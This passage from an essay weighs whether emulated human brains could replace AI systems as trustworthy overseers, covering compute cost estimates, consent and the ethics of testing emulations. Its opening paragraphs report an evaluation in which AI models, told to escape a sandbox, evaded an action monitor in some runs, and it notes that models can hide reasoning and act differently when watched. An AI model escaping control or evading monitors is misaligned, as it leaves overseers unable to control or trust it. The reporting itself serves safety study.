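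In another test, researchers told models to escape from a sandbox, a restricted environment, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The version tested had its safeguards turned off but still refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

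These results make it harder to be confident in AI systems, but they do little to help the case for emulation. A person can also solve a hard problem in her head, choose what to leave out when she explains it, and behave differently when someone is watching, so an emulated person would lack the advantage that models are losing. The better argument for emulation is that we understand human motives, but this is reassuring only if the copy is accurate and her new circumstances have not changed her.

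Binder's argument about testing is stronger. AISI could run the same escape test on a model many times, then change the sandbox and start over. Doing this to an emulated person would be much more expensive and, if she is conscious, much harder to justify.

### What an hour of thought would cost

To estimate the cost, Binder starts from one of Zanichelli and colleagues' models, which divides each neuron into five electrical compartments. The computer updates every synapse 10,000 times a second, using about eight arithmetic operations each time, or 80,000 a second. For all the synapses in a human brain, this comes to

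170 trillion × 80,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.

The neurons add only about 2%. An H100, a chip widely used for AI, can perform about 67 trillion operations a second on this kind of work, so the emulation would need roughly 200,000 of them. In practice it would need more, because the chips could not fetch the data for every synapse fast enough. Binder estimates 400,000 to a million.

Most of this work is unnecessary. A typical neuron in the cortex fires between one and five times a second, so nothing happens at a synapse during almost all of the 10,000 updates. A better program would leave each synapse alone until a spike arrived, then calculate in one go how it had changed since the last one. This takes about 100 operations per spike. At one spike a second, the synapses need

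170 trillion × 100 = 1.7 × 10¹⁶ operations a second,

which is 800 times less. The total falls by a factor of only about 44, because the computer still has to update the neurons at every step. Binder expects a gain of between 10 and 50 times once he allows for the delays of sending spikes between thousands of chips.

Memory then becomes the limit. The emulation has to store the state of every synapse, including the information needed for learning, even while the synapse is idle. Binder estimates that this takes about 3.5 petabytes, or 3.5 million gigabytes, with the numbers stored at reduced precision. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so one person would fill about 40,000 chips. He gets lower figures by deleting the weakest synapses. The table uses his rounded chip counts, a rental price of $2 per chip per hour and an expert who charges $200 an hour.

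| Synapses deleted | Memory | Chips | Cost of running for an hour | Cost of an hour's thought, compared with the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 petabytes | 40,000 | $80,000 | 80–400 times |
| Some of the weakest | 2 petabytes | 20,000 | $40,000 | 40–200 times |
| Most of the weakest | 1 petabyte | 10,000 | $20,000 | 20–100 times |

The lower multiple in each row assumes that the emulation thinks five times as fast as a living person, which Binder considers about the maximum. With 20,000 chips, each chip must update about 4.3 million neurons, which takes 11 microseconds per step. At five times human speed, each step can last 20 microseconds, which leaves some time for communication between chips. At ten times human speed, it can last only 10, which is too short even for the calculation. Linssen and Koene think running an emulation faster would be almost trivial with enough computing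 power, but adding chips does not remove the delay in sending signals between them.

Binder uses the middle row as his central estimate, which is optimistic about emulation. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works properly without its weakest synapses, and the brain is thought to store memories in its synapses. The first row is the safer assumption for a copy that is valuable only if it is the same person.

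The level of detail matters even more. If the model also had to track the chemistry inside each cell, it would need 10²⁵ operations a second by Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate. That is about 700,000 times Binder's starting figure, and no plausible saving would make it affordable. On the other hand, chips with four times the memory for the same rent would cut the cost to about a quarter. At the 2023 workshop, Michael Andregg of the computing company Fathom Radiant thought the problem might be easier than people assume if modelling circuits is enough, and expected the requirements to fall within five to ten years. He also warned that many estimates overlook the resources that communication requires.

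If the price of computing halved every two years, an emulation that now costs 40 times as much as an expert would cost the same in about eleven years. But AI is already far cheaper than emulation, and its price would fall over the same period too. Binder calculates that the 20,000 chips could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. He also compares the cost of a 2,000-word memo, which is a few cents for a model and about a million times more for an emulation working several hours. This exaggerates the gap because it leaves out the long reasoning a model may do before it writes, but even a hundredfold correction would leave the emulation about 10,000 times as expensive.

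Jacob Cannell's economic parity test also includes the cost of the scan. Binder estimates that a scan would cost $4 billion, as much as running one copy for about eleven years, so an operator with many copies would spend far more on computing than on scanning. On these figures, emulation fails the test by a wide margin.

Operators might reduce the cost by training a smaller neural network to imitate the emulation. Binder cites Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that 10¹⁵ operations a second may be enough for the brain's cognitive work, several hundred times less than the improved emulation needs. But the smaller network might fail in unfamiliar situations, as other fitted models do. To teach it how a person's beliefs develop over a year, the operators might have to run the emulation for a year, which would cost about $350 million.

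### Consent, failed copies and testing

Because the scan destroys the brain, the first volunteer would have to die, or be dead already. This could rule out the most trustworthy candidates, who might have families and good reasons to stay alive. Someone eager to die and return as powerful software might be a poor choice.

The first copies would probably have faults, and finding those faults would require running the copies. If an emulation is conscious, each failed attempt could be a confused or suffering person. Linssen and Koene consider a case in which an emulated person asks her operator to stop the simulation and destroy the backups, which they compare to euthanasia. Some operators or governments might refuse such a request. Linssen and Koene want the law to establish who is liable for defects in an upload, including harm from running it for a long time on too crude a model. Practising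 on animals would not entirely avoid the problem. A summary of an article by Anders Sandberg, *Can software suffer?* (2014), describes ethical challenges in emulating animal brains as well as human ones.

People disagree about which capacities give a being moral status and how to detect them. At the 2024 workshop, Janis Hesse of the University of California, Berkeley, described experiments suggesting that conscious perception arises when the brain sends its predictions back towards the senses. Researchers could look for the same pattern in an emulation. Finding it would show that the emulation processes information as a conscious brain does, but some people would still doubt that it felt anything.

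If emulations do matter morally, ordinary safety testing becomes hard to defend. Suppose that an operator wants to be 95% sure that an emulated overseer would betray a trust less than once in 10,000 opportunities. This would take about 30,000 realistic tests without a single betrayal, because

(1 − 1/10,000)³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

If each test lasted an hour, 30,000 tests at $40,000 an hour would cost $1.2 billion. Either one emulation would live through almost three and a half years of staged temptations, or 30,000 copies would live through an hour each and then be switched off or kept running at great expense. They could not know they were being tested, so they could hardly give informed consent.

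After testing, controlling an emulated person would still conflict with treating her well. Reading her thoughts would help an operator detect a plot, but it would be an extreme invasion of privacy. Linssen and Koene suggest that the law could let emulated people own the hardware they run on, as people own their bodies. This would protect her from a cruel operator, but it would also prevent a worried one from switching her off. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) warn against both creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration. It would be very hard to argue that a faithful emulation did not deserve such consideration.

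Robert Long told the 2023 workshop that some AI systems could soon deserve moral consideration. If they do, the tests that AISI runs on them would also need a justification. For now, the case for protecting an emulated human is much clearer than the case for protecting an AI system, so her operators would have less freedom to test whether she was safe.

### The uses that remain

Using emulations as ordinary overseers makes little sense, since $40,000 would buy 200 hours of a living expert's time. A small council of emulations for the most important decisions makes more sense. Twenty copies would cost about $7 billion a year, which a rich government could afford if it thought they would prevent a catastrophe. But twenty living people with good AI tools would cost almost nothing by comparison, and appointing them would not require anyone's death. The copies would offer only a modest gain in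 speed and the chance to have one exceptionally trusted person in twenty places. Binder doubts that they would add much political legitimacy.

A more ambitious plan is to enhance an emulated person gradually until she becomes a superintelligence with human values. The critic thinks this might work. Binder objects that even small chemical changes alter personality, and that making someone vastly more intelligent is a much larger change, whose effects might be harder to interpret than those of modifying an engineered AI system. The plan also requires an accurate copy and a long moratorium, during which other developers stop improving their own AI while she catches up. Its supporters have no way to show in advance that her values would survive.

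If researchers used an emulation only to study human values, they could run it slowly and briefly, and would not have to give it any power. Binder thinks this would add little, because language models have already learned a great deal about human values from text, and researchers can interview living people. But text and interviews record what people say they value, whereas an emulation would let scientists trace how concern for another person arises and what happens when they interfere with it. A conscious person's moral status should rule out interfering with her concern for others, but researchers could avoid experimenting on a conscious person by modelling only the relevant circuits.
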